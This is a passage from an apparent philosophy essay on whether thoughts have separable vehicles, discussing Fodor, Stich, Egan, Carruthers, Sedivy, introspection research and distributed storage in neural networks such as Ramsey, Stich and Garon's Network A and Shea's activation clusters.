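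This reply saves the theory from the example, but accepting it means conceding that talk of what a system "thinks" can be accurate and useful when no vehicle carries the thought. The reply also depends heavily on what "consults" means. In a program with separate instructions and data, a programmer can look for the place where the program retrieves a rule. In a neural network, a habit like the queen's could be spread across the weights, and it is much less clear what would count as consulting it. One could ask whether the network ever weighs the rule against something else, such as the danger to the queen in the current position. If early queen moves simply result from how the network scores positions, Dennett's description fits. How much of what people call belief is of that kind is an empirical question that Fodor's slogan doesn't answer.

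### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Fodor also distinguished systems that represent from systems that don't, in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the worry behind this distinction, which is that without a principled line there is no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips.

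A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims away from bright light. The intensity of light figures in laws of nature, so a law can connect the light to the swimming without any help from representations. Being a crumpled shirt figures in no law. Shirts obey laws because of their weight or chemical composition, and crumpled shirts come in endlessly many physical arrangements. Fodor calls such properties nonnomic. Yet people notice crumpled shirts and iron them, and it seems puzzling that a property without laws could help to explain this. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic Properties and the Computational Model of Mind*, quotes Fodor's solution at length. In outline, it has three steps:

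1. The shirt's lawful properties, such as the way it reflects light, cause sensory states in the person.
2. From these states the person infers that the thing is a crumpled shirt, and so represents it as one.
3. Given the person's other states, such as a wish to look tidy, this representation leads to ironing. A law can cover this step, because it connects behaviour with how the person represents the shirt.

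Campbell concludes from this that selective responses to nonnomic properties are what separate every organism with representational states from every organism without them. Fodor admits that there is no strict test for this, but he suggests three signs. The organism may say what it is responding to. Its behaviour may follow the presence of shirts more closely than it follows any one set of lawful properties. Other organisms may behave differently in front of the same shirt because they know different things.

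Campbell objects that the first step explains too much, because if the reflected light and the resulting inference are enough to cause the ironing, the fact that the thing is a shirt adds nothing to the explanation. Someone who sees a car crash and someone who mistakes a film stunt for one may both call an ambulance for the same internal reasons, though only the first saw an accident.

Campbell also finds the criterion circular. Paramecia usually flee the sun, so perhaps they recognise it and sometimes mistake a lamp for it. Fodor can answer that their behaviour follows the intensity of the light more closely than the presence of the sun. Campbell accepts that the signs separate people from paramecia, but he argues that we would already have to know which creatures have representations to know that the signs are reliable. Silvers, too, thinks that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments for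 the distinction inconclusive.

Image classifiers make the criterion harder still to apply. Campbell remarked that it would be surprising if anyone could build a detector that responded only to crumpled shirts, and that such a machine would make being a crumpled shirt a lawful property after all. A trained network makes mistakes, but it can recognise clothing across very different arrangements of pixels. Its output correlates more closely with the presence of shirts than with any single pattern of light, which is Fodor's second sign. If the network meets the criterion, then a system that only labels pictures has mental representations. We could say instead that it merely detects typical properties of shirts, but then we would need a reason not to say the same about people.

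Either way, the criterion concerns what a state responds to, while use-detachability depends on which computations use the state. A "shirt" state in a classifier could respond to a nonnomic property and still be used only by the step that prints the label.

### Stich: what is content for?

Stephen Stich used the formality condition to challenge the role of content in psychology. If mental processes respond only to the form of symbols, it is unclear why psychologists should mention what the symbols mean. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, calls this "Stich's puzzle". Stich recalls arguing that the cognitive psychology of the time did not use contentful states and had good reason not to. He described that psychology, in Fodor's phrase, as "really a kind of logical syntax (only psychologized)".

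One of his reasons was the autonomy argument. An exact physical replica of a woman, made last night, would move and talk as she does, so a science of behaviour should treat the two alike. But the woman remembers her wedding, and the replica never had one. If their thoughts are about different things but their behaviour is the same, then the content of the thoughts doesn't explain the behaviour. Fodor discusses a similar case from Hilary Putnam, about a planet where the stuff people call "water" isn't H2O. The same things happen in the inhabitants' heads as in ours, but on Putnam's view they aren't thinking about water.

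Fodor replies, in a passage from *Psychosemantics* that Devitt quotes, that the laws of psychology concern content while the mechanisms behind them are computational. People who want coffee and believe there is some in the kitchen tend, other things being equal, to go to the kitchen. This generalisation could hold for an English speaker and a Finnish speaker even if their inner symbols had nothing in common. A theory that mentioned only symbols would need a separate law for each speaker.

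Vehicle-detachability thus makes content useful in explanation. If each content had exactly one vehicle, any law about the content could be restated as a law about the vehicle, and Stich's case would be very strong. He can still reply that an account of any one person's symbols and their effects would fully explain that person's behaviour. That seems right, but psychologists still need content to describe what many people have in common. Similarly, a researcher who traces one model's output to a particular direction may not need the word "France", but needs it, or something like it, to say what two models with different directions share.

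Fodor's account also has to explain why a symbol's effects match its content, since the effects depend on the symbol's internal properties and the content depends on external ones. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, argue that computational properties can't guarantee a relation to the outside world. They quote Fodor's own remark that such a guarantee would be as though having ears ensured that one has siblings. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor answers that no guarantee is necessary, because the world is orderly enough that thinkers with the right inner symbols are nearly always in contact with the right things. This may well be enough for human psychology, but it makes the match between form and content depend on the environment, so a symbol that moves to a new environment might keep all its effects and lose its content.

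### Content as inferential role

According to inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, a symbol's content can't be separated from its use, because the symbol gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. The view is most plausible for words like "and". Someone who never infers "A" from "A and B" doesn't mean *and* by that word, and it is hard to think of anything in the environment that could cause the symbol the way cats cause CAT.

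If inferential role determines the content of every symbol, a symbol's content may change when it gains a new consumer. Suppose a network has a state that means France and uses it only to answer questions about capitals. Further training then teaches the network to use the same state for questions about currencies. Fodor would say that the state still means France and has gained a consumer. A strict inferential-role theorist would say that its content has changed, if only slightly, because it now takes part in new inferences.

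Fodor rejected this kind of theory, and with it analyticity, the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, counts both rejections among his main proposals. The two are connected because, if every inference contributes to content, people who disagree about anything to do with whales have different whale concepts, and so are hardly disagreeing about the same thing. To avoid this, the theorist has to say which inferences count, perhaps including "whales are animals" but not "whales are good to watch from Iceland". But that looks like the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Fodor, following W. V. Quine, thought nobody could draw. He and Ernest Lepore made a similar objection to Paul Churchland's account of content in neural networks.

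The complaint is strong against theories that count every inference, but weaker against those that accept degrees of similarity, since two people's concepts might be similar enough for most purposes without being identical. A mixed theory could also explain the content of CAT by its causal connections to cats and the content of AND by the inferences it is used in. Fodor's separation of content from use would then hold for many symbols, but not for the logical ones that connect them.

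### Egan: real vehicles, convenient contents

Frances Egan accepts that computational systems have vehicles and that these vehicles cause the systems' behavior. In a series of papers and the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she denies that the vehicles' contents are a further fact of the same kind. She argues that an explanation in cognitive science specifies what mathematical function a mechanism computes and how it does so. On her view, descriptions of what the mechanism's states are about are a gloss that theorists add to connect the computation with the task that interests them.

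She often uses the example of David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr proposed that one stage of the visual system takes in the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths it, and computes a quantity whose sign changes where the brightness changes sharply. In our surroundings, such changes often occur at the edges of objects, so it is natural to say that the resulting states represent edges. If the changes usually came from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but a theorist would describe its states differently. If the mechanism processed sound instead of light, it would not be useful to describe its states as representing edges.

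Defenders of content reply that content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. A climber reaches safely for a ledge because her visual state is right about where the edge is, and falls when it is wrong. Egan can accept this way of talking and still hold that the function, along with facts about light and edges, explains the climber's success. Whether content adds anything then depends partly on whether a theory like Fodor's can specify exactly what a state is about without relying on anyone's interests.

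Philosophers disagree about how close such theories have come to succeeding. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said people there generally regard the project as a failure because nobody properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's writer thinks instead that Fodor, Millikan and others made important progress. In a comment, Egan says that no existing naturalistic theory picks out contents that are both fine-grained and determinate. The "Morocco" feature gives her claim some support, since its causes and its effects suggest different contents.

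Much of the question about detachability would remain if Egan were right. Whether a single pattern affects a model's answers about a country's capital, language and currency, and whether two models use different patterns for the same job, are questions of cause and effect. But the requirement that a second consumer use the pattern "as carrying c" would depend on a gloss. One researcher might say that the pattern means France, and another that it means "the word 'France' fits here". They could agree about all its consumers and still disagree about which ones use it for what it means.

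## Carruthers and the idea of thought without a vehicle

Fodor held that people think in a mental language that nobody speaks. Peter Carruthers has argued that some human thinking uses ordinary languages such as English instead. Suppose someone silently says "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel" and then walks to work. If those words are the thought that led to the walk, the thought's vehicle is an English sentence. If they only report the thought, it has some other vehicle or, on a more radical view, no vehicle at all.

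Carruthers does not hold the radical view, though it is easy to misread him that way because he discusses "purely propositional" thoughts, which people report having without words or images. Philosophers who do hold it, such as Sonia Sedivy, argue for it on quite different grounds.

### Speech that carries a thought and speech that reports it

In *Conscious thinking* (1998), Carruthers asks whether inner speech, the sentences people imagine hearing or saying, is constitutive of thought or expressive of it. Inner speech is constitutive if the imagined sentence is at least part of the thought, and expressive if it only puts into words a thought that already has another vehicle. The same distinction applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

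An imagined sentence s with the content c constitutes the thought if s has the causes and effects typical of thinking c, and no other state with the same content comes between s and those effects. If the brain translates s into a non-verbal state t, and t produces the decision to walk, the thought is t. This causal test is stricter than asking whether the person needed the sentence. Someone may need notes to finish a long argument, even if they do all the thinking in another format and look at the notes only to find their place.

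Carruthers limits his claim to conscious propositional thoughts, roughly those that a clause such as "that the world is getting warmer" can report accurately. The claim does not cover conscious thinking in images rather than sentences, as someone might do when working out how to fit awkward boxes into a car. It is also only about how human minds happen to work, not about what any possible thinker would need.

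His argument has three main premises:

1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it directly, without the sort of interpretation it takes to find out what other people think.
2. If inner speech only expresses thoughts, the thinker learns about those thoughts by interpreting the speech, so they aren't conscious.
3. The thinker learns about thoughts that don't appear in inner speech by self-interpretation as well, so they aren't conscious either.

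If all three are true, either conscious propositional thoughts are partly made of natural-language sentences or there are no such thoughts. The second option is a mild form of eliminativism, since it doesn't deny unconscious thoughts or conscious images. In 1998 Carruthers thought it somewhat more reasonable to accept that conscious propositional thoughts exist, but he left the choice to his readers.

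Carruthers supports the premise about direct knowledge by contrasting consciously having a jealous thought with realising from one's own behaviour that one must be jealous. He allows that the brain may do plenty of computing to make a thought available, but he denies that the thinker relies on other beliefs, for example about their circumstances or what they were thinking a moment ago. Some philosophers think that all introspection relies on such beliefs, and he has no further argument against them. He suggests that they read the rest of the paper as showing what would follow if they were wrong.

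The premise about expressive speech rests on examples like "I just have time to get to the bank". If the sentence only reports a thought, the thinker has to work out whether that thought was about money or a river, perhaps by noticing that there is no river nearby. The objection that thinkers know what they meant assumes that they have direct access to an unspoken intention, which Carruthers denies.

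Another objection is that the sentence gets its meaning from the thought that caused it, and so doesn't need interpretation. Carruthers replies in Millikan's terms that the sentence's consumer has no access to that thought. If it did, it wouldn't need the sentence. A speaker's words also get their meaning from the speaker's thoughts, but a listener still has to interpret them. The same reply applies whenever a new consumer uses a vehicle. The vehicle's history may give it its content, but the consumer can use only what is in the vehicle now and what the consumer itself contributes.

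The constitutive view requires interpretation too, because the brain has to parse an imagined sentence just as it parses a heard one. Carruthers answers that on the expressive view the interpretation follows the thought, while on the constitutive view the brain interprets the sentence first, and the interpreted sentence then has the effects of the thought.

This answer works only if the words and their meaning form a single state. If interpreting a sentence means building a separate non-verbal state that carries its meaning, that state, rather than the sentence, is the thought. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), Carruthers offers possible cases where no such state is built. He suggests that people can do exact long division only by manipulating numerals, and that a logic course may teach someone to move from sentence to sentence in ways they would never move between the corresponding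 non-verbal thoughts. These examples are plausible, but they cover only a small part of what people call conscious thinking.

### Thoughts that people report without words

Many people say they sometimes know exactly what they are thinking without experiencing any words or images. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe such reports in detail. They use Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, typically six times a day. Participants immediately note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within 24 hours. They repeat this over several days because people get better at describing their experience with practice.

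One participant, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. Her thought was specifically about those two vehicles, but she was aware of no words or images for Julio, the car or the truck. A second participant, Evelyn, was wondering whether one internet provider was cheaper than another. During the interview she worded this thought in at least four slightly different ways, whereas people who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words.

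Hurlburt and Akhter cite a study of 30 students in which such thoughts occurred in 22% of all sampled moments. Individual students' rates ranged from zero to 80%, and eight students reported none.

Carruthers accepts that people have wordless thoughts, but not that they observe them. In his 1996 book *Language, Thought and Consciousness* he discusses Diane, a participant in an earlier study, whose beeper sounded while she was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, thinking that it might go to waste because she didn't usually eat breakfast, and considering the expense. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew Diane's habits and saw her looking at the price could have guessed these thoughts. Perhaps Diane also guessed them, but so quickly that she felt she was observing them.

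People do guess at the reasons for their own behavior without noticing that they are guessing. Carruthers describes experiments in which people choosing between identical items, such as shirts, tended to prefer those on the right but explained their choices by quality or appearance. He also describes patients whose brain halves can't exchange information because surgeons have cut the connection between them. When experimenters show the instruction "Walk!" to the right half only, the patient may stand up and start to leave. The left half, which produces speech, didn't receive the instruction, and when asked why he is leaving, the patient may say he is going to get a Coke from the fridge.

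Carruthers argues that it is simpler to suppose that people always interpret themselves than that they sometimes do and sometimes don't, without being able to tell the difference. He doesn't claim that these experiments rule out direct knowledge of wordless thoughts. His argument still seems hasty, because the people in the experiments were mostly wrong about why they had done something. Evelyn was only reporting what she was wondering about, and someone can be wrong about why they made a choice but right about what they are wondering. The patient's remark about the Coke comes closer to a false report of a current thought, since it states an intention. But the left half of the brain may have formed that intention while making up the explanation.

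Hurlburt and Akhter object that Carruthers's argument would count equally against reports of inner speech and images. They also ask why people who are guessing would choose a kind of thinking they believe is impossible. Evelyn seemed almost helpless as she described this kind of thinking, and Diane could have said she felt uneasy about the price instead. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, new participants are more likely to make the opposite mistake and report inner speech where there was none.

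The second objection is only partly convincing. On Carruthers's account, people guess what they were thinking, not how they were thinking it. Diane might guess that she was wondering about the price and then, when the interviewer asks, search her memory for words or images and find none. She would then have to give the odd answer even if her original report was a guess. Carruthers allowed in 2002 that people might report inner speech wrongly because they assume thought must be in words. Hurlburt and Akhter grant that he could be right about unsymbolized thinking. They add that most of the studies come from Hurlburt and his colleagues, so independent replication would help.

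But this disagreement hardly matters to the question of vehicles, because Hurlburt and Akhter describe only what people experience, and accept that all thinking might still be in words at some deeper level. Fodor could say that Abigail's wondering was a relation to a Mentalese sentence that she didn't experience.

### What a "purely propositional" thought lacks

A thought could lack words and images, a conscious vehicle, or any vehicle at all. Carruthers treats these possibilities very differently.

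Carruthers accepts that people think without words or images, and denies only that such thoughts are conscious if they are propositional. His evidence includes a case studied by the language researcher Rosemary Varley, in which brain damage had left a man unable to produce or understand sentences. Almost all the man's remaining words were nouns, but he still drove, looked after the family finances and passed tests that required him to work out what someone with a false belief would do.

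A thought lacks a conscious vehicle if the thinker is aware of its content but not of the state that carries it. Carruthers describes how this could happen. Suppose someone thinks it is raining by having a Mentalese sentence S in their belief box. A mechanism could automatically copy S into a longer sentence that means "I have just thought that S". The person would immediately know what they were thinking but would know nothing about S. S would also be use-detachable, since both ordinary reasoning and self-report would use it. Carruthers considers such a mechanism coherent but doubts that humans have one, because of the evidence that they interpret themselves.

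Carruthers does not accept thoughts without a vehicle, and *Conscious thinking* never suggests them. In that paper, the vehicle of an unworded thought may be a Mentalese sentence or a pattern of activations in a neural network. He is more explicit in 2002, when he takes thoughts to be separate states with their own parts and effects, and says that distinct thoughts have "distinct physical realizations".

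Carruthers calls this realism about thoughts an assumption, though he gives some support for it. Apes keep track of who is friends with whom, who has groomed whom and who has fallen out with whom, and they can update this knowledge after a single event. He finds it very hard to see how they could do so unless they represented individuals and relations separately, so that one representation can change while the others stay the same. He allows that mental models or images, rather than sentences, might carry some thoughts.

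### Language as a shared format

By 2002 Carruthers no longer regarded conscious thinking as the most basic role of language in thought. He assumes that the mind contains modules, specialised systems for dealing with physical objects, numbers, other people's minds and so on. Each module can produce thoughts without language. He hypothesises that people use sentences to combine thoughts from different modules and reason further with the result.

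These sentences don't have to be conscious. They can occur at what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls logical form, or LF, a level of representation with words and grammatical structure but no sounds. In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers gives the example of someone looking for a toy in a room. One module supplies "The toy is near a long wall" and another "The toy is near the blue wall". The language system combines them into "The toy is near the long blue wall". Other modules can then work on the combined thought, because the language system both receives thoughts from the modules and sends them back. Such a sentence would be a highly use-detachable vehicle.

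The main evidence comes from studies of how animals and people reorient themselves. In 1986 Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back with the food hidden. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They ignored colours and smells that distinguished the two corners, although rats can use such cues in other tasks. Young children also rely on the shape of the room. Adults normally combine shape and colour, but Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues found in 1999 that adults failed to do so while repeating a stream of speech. Repeating a rhythm did not have this effect.

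Some critics suggested that words merely help people remember or pay attention to the relevant features. Carruthers replies that the only known predictor of young children's success was whether they used "left" and "right" in their own speech. Children could already use spatial information but had trouble with colour, so if words merely helped memory, colour words should have made the difference.

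That is a reasonable answer to the memory theory, but it doesn't show that sentences carry the combined thought. The abilities to say "left" and to combine shape with colour might develop together for some other reason. Repeating speech might also occupy a system that both talking and combining information depend on. The experiments make it plausible that adults need the language system for this task, but they could need it even if it doesn't contain the vehicle of the combined thought.

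Keith Frankish, another philosopher who gives language a role in thought, objected to a different part of the proposal. In a commentary on the 2002 paper, he argued that there was no evidence that people unconsciously combine thoughts from different modules, so perhaps they do so only in inner speech. If so, unconscious LF sentences would not be needed to combine them. Carruthers says that his main claim doesn't depend on LF in particular. It requires only that representations in the language system, of whatever form, combine the thoughts.

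On Frankish's theory, a person can decide to accept an imagined sentence. Someone who accepts "The world is getting warmer" adopts a policy of using that sentence as a premise, and so reasons and acts much as if they believed it. In 1998 and 2002, Carruthers counted this as one way inner speech could be part of thinking.

Carruthers changed his mind in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). Suppose a person says inwardly "I'll walk to work" and then walks. He argues there that the sentence leads to the walking only because the person believes they have committed themselves and wants to keep their commitments. A real decision would settle the matter without such further reasoning, so the sentence isn't the decision. His test is still whether anything comes between the sentence and its effects, but he had once thought this case would pass it.

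In the book, Carruthers thus takes the other side of the 1998 dilemma, arguing that people always know their own judgements and decisions through interpretation, so these are never conscious. *The Centered Mind* (2015) adds that conscious reflection consists of sensory images, including imagined speech, which judgements, goals and decisions guide without becoming conscious themselves. Carruthers concluded that the vehicles of judgements are never conscious, not that judgements have no vehicles.

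### Whether sentences are explicit enough

English sentences may also leave too much unspecified to serve as vehicles of thought. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique call this the argument from explicitness. They hold that a vehicle of thought must make explicit what the thought is, and that natural-language sentences don't. The sentence "I just have time to get to the bank" can express a thought about a financial bank or a riverbank, but the person thinking it normally knows which one they mean.

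Carruthers's papers suggest some replies. LF removes part of the ambiguity. The English sentence "Every guest admired a painting" can mean that they all admired the same painting or that different guests admired different ones, and these would be two different sentences at LF. Carruthers, following Chomsky, concedes that some ambiguity remains. If someone thinks "He saw the book in the window and bought it", LF leaves open whether the man bought the copy on display or another copy of the same book. Other systems settle this when necessary.

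This is a good reply as long as the thinker hasn't settled it either, since a thought can be as unspecific as a sentence. But suppose two people both think that sentence and then see a copy still in the window. One is puzzled because they had the display copy in mind, while the other isn't surprised because they had assumed the man bought a different copy. Both had the same LF sentence, so another state must explain the difference.

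A further reply is that an imagined sentence comes to mind already interpreted, so the thinker hears "bank" as a place for money. Carruthers also explains how thinkers can say what they have just thought without interpreting themselves. They repeat the sentence inside a longer one, such as "I have just thought that I have time to get to the bank", and the repeated sentence automatically keeps its content. This may explain how people know their own thoughts, but not what makes a thought be about money.

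However, the demand for explicitness can be too strict. If a vehicle had to determine its content by itself, Fodor's symbols would fail too, because Sam and Misha can each have the same symbol for "I'm ill" and think different things. A more reasonable requirement is that vehicles differ whenever a difference in content affects what the thinker does next. Someone thinking of a bank might take a bank card if they mean the financial kind, or a fishing rod if they mean the river kind. The word "bank" alone doesn't meet this requirement, but the word together with its interpretation could.

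Carruthers's early view allows for this, since he claimed only that sentences partly constitute thoughts. But the more the interpretation explains about what the thinker does, the less is left for the sentence to explain. At some point the constitutive view becomes hard to distinguish from the view that a non-verbal state carries the thought and the words accompany it.

### Sedivy's case against vehicles

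Sedivy argued in 2004 that a person's thoughts have no vehicles at all. Her claim concerns the "personal level", meaning what whole people think and perceive, as opposed to what goes on in parts of their brains. She builds on Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for whom the content of a person's thoughts depends on how best to interpret that person. One can reconstruct this part of her argument in four steps:

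1. If a type of brain state is the vehicle of a content, states of that type must go with contents of one kind, and it must be possible to identify the type without mentioning the content.
2. What a person thinks depends on which interpretation makes the most rational sense of everything the person says and does.
3. Physical and functional types of brain state depend on what generally causes what, and standards of rationality play no part in identifying them.
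4. New evidence about the person can therefore always change the best interpretation while the brain state stays in the same type, so no type of brain state is reliably enough connected with a content to be its vehicle.

Suppose scientists find a brain state that occurs whenever Tom seems to think his neighbour is honest. They later learn that Tom lends the neighbour tools but never money. It now makes more sense to say that Tom thinks his neighbour is harmless, although the scientists would still classify the brain state the same way.

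Sedivy doesn't deny that people need brains to think, and her position is compatible with Davidson's view that every mental event is also a physical event. That makes her conclusion weaker than it sounds. If each of Tom's thoughts is a particular event in his brain, each may have a vehicle on that occasion, even if no law connects that type of event with that content. She can rule this out only by requiring, as step 1 does, that vehicles come in types with stable contents.

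That requirement looks too strong, because the letters "gift" are a vehicle even though they mean different things to different readers. Sedivy can answer that conventions fix what words mean, but brain states have no such conventions. On a view like Millikan's, however, evolution and learning can do for brain states much of what conventions do for words. The need to revise an interpretation doesn't show that there was no vehicle either, since a scholar can correct the translation of a clay tablet without concluding that the tablet had no message.

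A follower of Davidson would reply that there is no fact about what Tom thinks beyond the best interpretation of him, whereas the tablet's author meant something in particular. The disagreement is then about whether thoughts are real inner states. Carruthers thinks they are, which is why he rejects Davidson's arguments about language and thought, and Sedivy's argument will have little force for anyone who agrees with him.

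In *Are Mental Contents Carried by Neural Vehicles?*, Raftopoulos (2017) defends vehicles more directly. He argues that Sedivy misreads Dennett by conflating the computational level of description (roughly, what a system computes) with the algorithmic level (how it does so). In his view, contents in neural networks are clearly distinct from the vehicles that carry them, even though what a pattern stands for can depend heavily on its context, which might seem to support Sedivy.

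Sedivy considers whether the vehicle could be the whole brain, or a large part of it working as a network in which many representations overlap. She answers that calling it a "vehicle" is then uninformative, because no particular content corresponds to any particular carrier. She is right about the whole brain, but a widely spread pattern still counts as a vehicle if changing it removes one thought and few others. Her argument gives no independent reason to think such patterns don't exist, and only experiments can show whether they do.

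Elsewhere in the paper, she draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to argue that sensations aren't vehicles of what people perceive. She rejects the idea that perception supplies raw evidence, without concepts, on which people then base beliefs. She compares such evidence to a gun in a murder trial, which supports a verdict only if somebody explains who used it and how. She argues that nothing in the mind could provide such an explanation, so perception must involve concepts from the start. Even if she is right, a brain state could be the vehicle of a perception that involves concepts.

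Steiner (2014), in *The delocalized mind*, also separates thoughts from vehicles, whether in the head or in the environment. He holds that judging is something persons do as members of a community who keep track of one another's commitments. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, distinguishes processes that explain why thoughts with a certain content exist at all, such as upbringing and evolution, from those that explain a particular thought, which are its vehicles. The social practices Steiner describes may well explain why anybody can judge that a contract is void, but they don't explain why one tenant made that judgement at ten past three and then phoned a lawyer, which a vehicle could explain.

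Sedivy limits her claim to persons, so finding a vehicle for "this city is in France" in a language model wouldn't refute her. Her argument also gives no reason to expect that researchers will fail to find one.

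## Whether networks store separate representations at all

A thought could have a vehicle that is inseparable from the rest of the system. An address book on a computer is easy to separate because it is a file that several programs can read. One program can use it to dial numbers and another to print envelopes, and the owner can delete one entry without affecting the others. A neural network has no such file. Its weights store everything it has learned and also do the computing, so there seems to be nothing separate for another process to use.

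### The same weights for every fact

A unit with only two weights shows why it is difficult to separate the facts a network has stored. The unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a whale has the input (1, 1), a trout has the input (1, −1), and an output of 1 means "lives in water". With the weights (0.5, 0.5), the unit gives 1 for the whale and 0 for the trout, so it is right about whales and wrong about trout. Training then changes the weights to (1, 0), which gives 1 for both. The unit has learned one new fact, about trout, but both of the weights that produced the correct answer about whales have changed. Philosophers call this superposed storage, because several items share the same weights.

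Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory worked like this. They start from the everyday assumption, which they call propositional modularity, that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and effects. For example, Henry might forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. In another example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about which of these beliefs led him to that conclusion, or whether both did.

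Older models of memory fit the assumption that representations are stored separately well. In a semantic network, which is not a neural network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, or check whether a search reached it.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small neural network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Each sentence was encoded as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two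 sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights, and many of them contribute to every answer. According to Ramsey and colleagues, no part of the network represents "Dogs have fur" in particular. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether that item played a part when the network evaluated "Cats have fur", although one can ask this about Clouseau's belief about the hotel.

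Network B had the same training plus a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new sentence would be one more node. But the weights of the two trained networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as representing the new sentence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with quite different weights, even when they learn exactly the same thing. Some of the differences between A and B may therefore have nothing to do with fish eggs. Training the finished Network A on the extra sentence and seeing what changed would be more informative. The two-weight unit suggests that the change would still be widespread.

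But widespread storage can be separable. When the unit learned about trout, its weights changed by (0.5, −0.5). This change adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the whale's input, so subtracting it would remove the fact about trout without changing the unit's answer about whales, even though the fact involves both weights. Ramsey and colleagues consider an objection of this kind, which compares a network to a word processor that scatters the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. They concede that an unnoticed code of this sort would seriously undermine their argument, but think it is up to critics to find one.

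That point is fair but limited. The unit's two facts separate neatly because the inputs for whale and trout are at right angles to each other. Network A's inputs overlap, since all the sentences about dogs share their first eight digits. Removing "Dogs have fur" might therefore damage "Dogs have paws". Whether it would has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the number of weights that changed.

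### What would follow for beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if the best account of human memory is a network whose storage is widely distributed and whose hidden units don't stand for anything in particular, then there are no beliefs. They add that the network has to be an account of thinking itself, not just of the wiring that carries out some other kind of thinking. They don't claim that any such account is true, and they point out that a reader who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist can use the same argument to reject such accounts.

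The step from "our theory of beliefs is wrong" to "there are no beliefs" needs some defence. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they described didn't exist. Chemists, however, dropped phlogiston altogether. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would go the way of phlogiston, because nothing in a network like theirs is similar enough to a belief to be identified with it, though they admit that such decisions are a matter of judgement. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs to tables instead. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables.

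Egan's comparison shows that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. The comparison would be more reassuring if we could say how beliefs depend on weights, as physicists can say roughly how a table depends on its atoms.

### Looking at activations instead

Some critics replied that Ramsey and colleagues should have looked at the network's hidden units, which are in a distinct state for each sentence. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Another sentence produces a different set of four values.

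Ramsey and colleagues answer that activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. If critics say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, the original problem returns, because the same weights underlie all the dispositions and one can't be active while the others are inactive.

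These are good answers about stored beliefs, but a vehicle doesn't have to last. A spoken sentence is gone in a few seconds, yet several people may have acted on it by then. Similarly, a network could keep its memory in superposed form and still produce separate, usable states whenever it runs. Network A could not show this because its hidden units have only one consumer, the output unit. In a transformer, many later layers can read the residual stream, and Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" was meant to test whether one particular pattern contributed to an answer, which is the kind of question Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for a network.

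But activations help only if there is a principled way to say when two of them count as the same vehicle. Nicholas Shea proposed one in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) he used such a proposal to argue for representation in neural networks. He treats the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. After training, the points for different inputs often fall into clusters, and Shea takes the clusters to be the vehicles. Small differences within a cluster can then be ignored for many purposes, just as a range of voltages counts as a 0 in a chip.

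One of his examples is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce written English. Its output units stood for individual speech sounds, and its training data didn't label those sounds as vowels or consonants. Yet when researchers grouped its hidden states by how close together they were, the broadest division was between vowels and consonants.

Closeness matters because the next layer applies the same weights to every state it receives, so nearby states are similar starting points for whatever that layer does. Shea finds the content of a cluster by collecting the training examples that land in it and asking what they share that examples in other clusters lack. The shared property also has to be relevant to the network's task. On this account, a network misrepresents a new example that lands among the vowels but isn't one, and will probably mispronounce it too.

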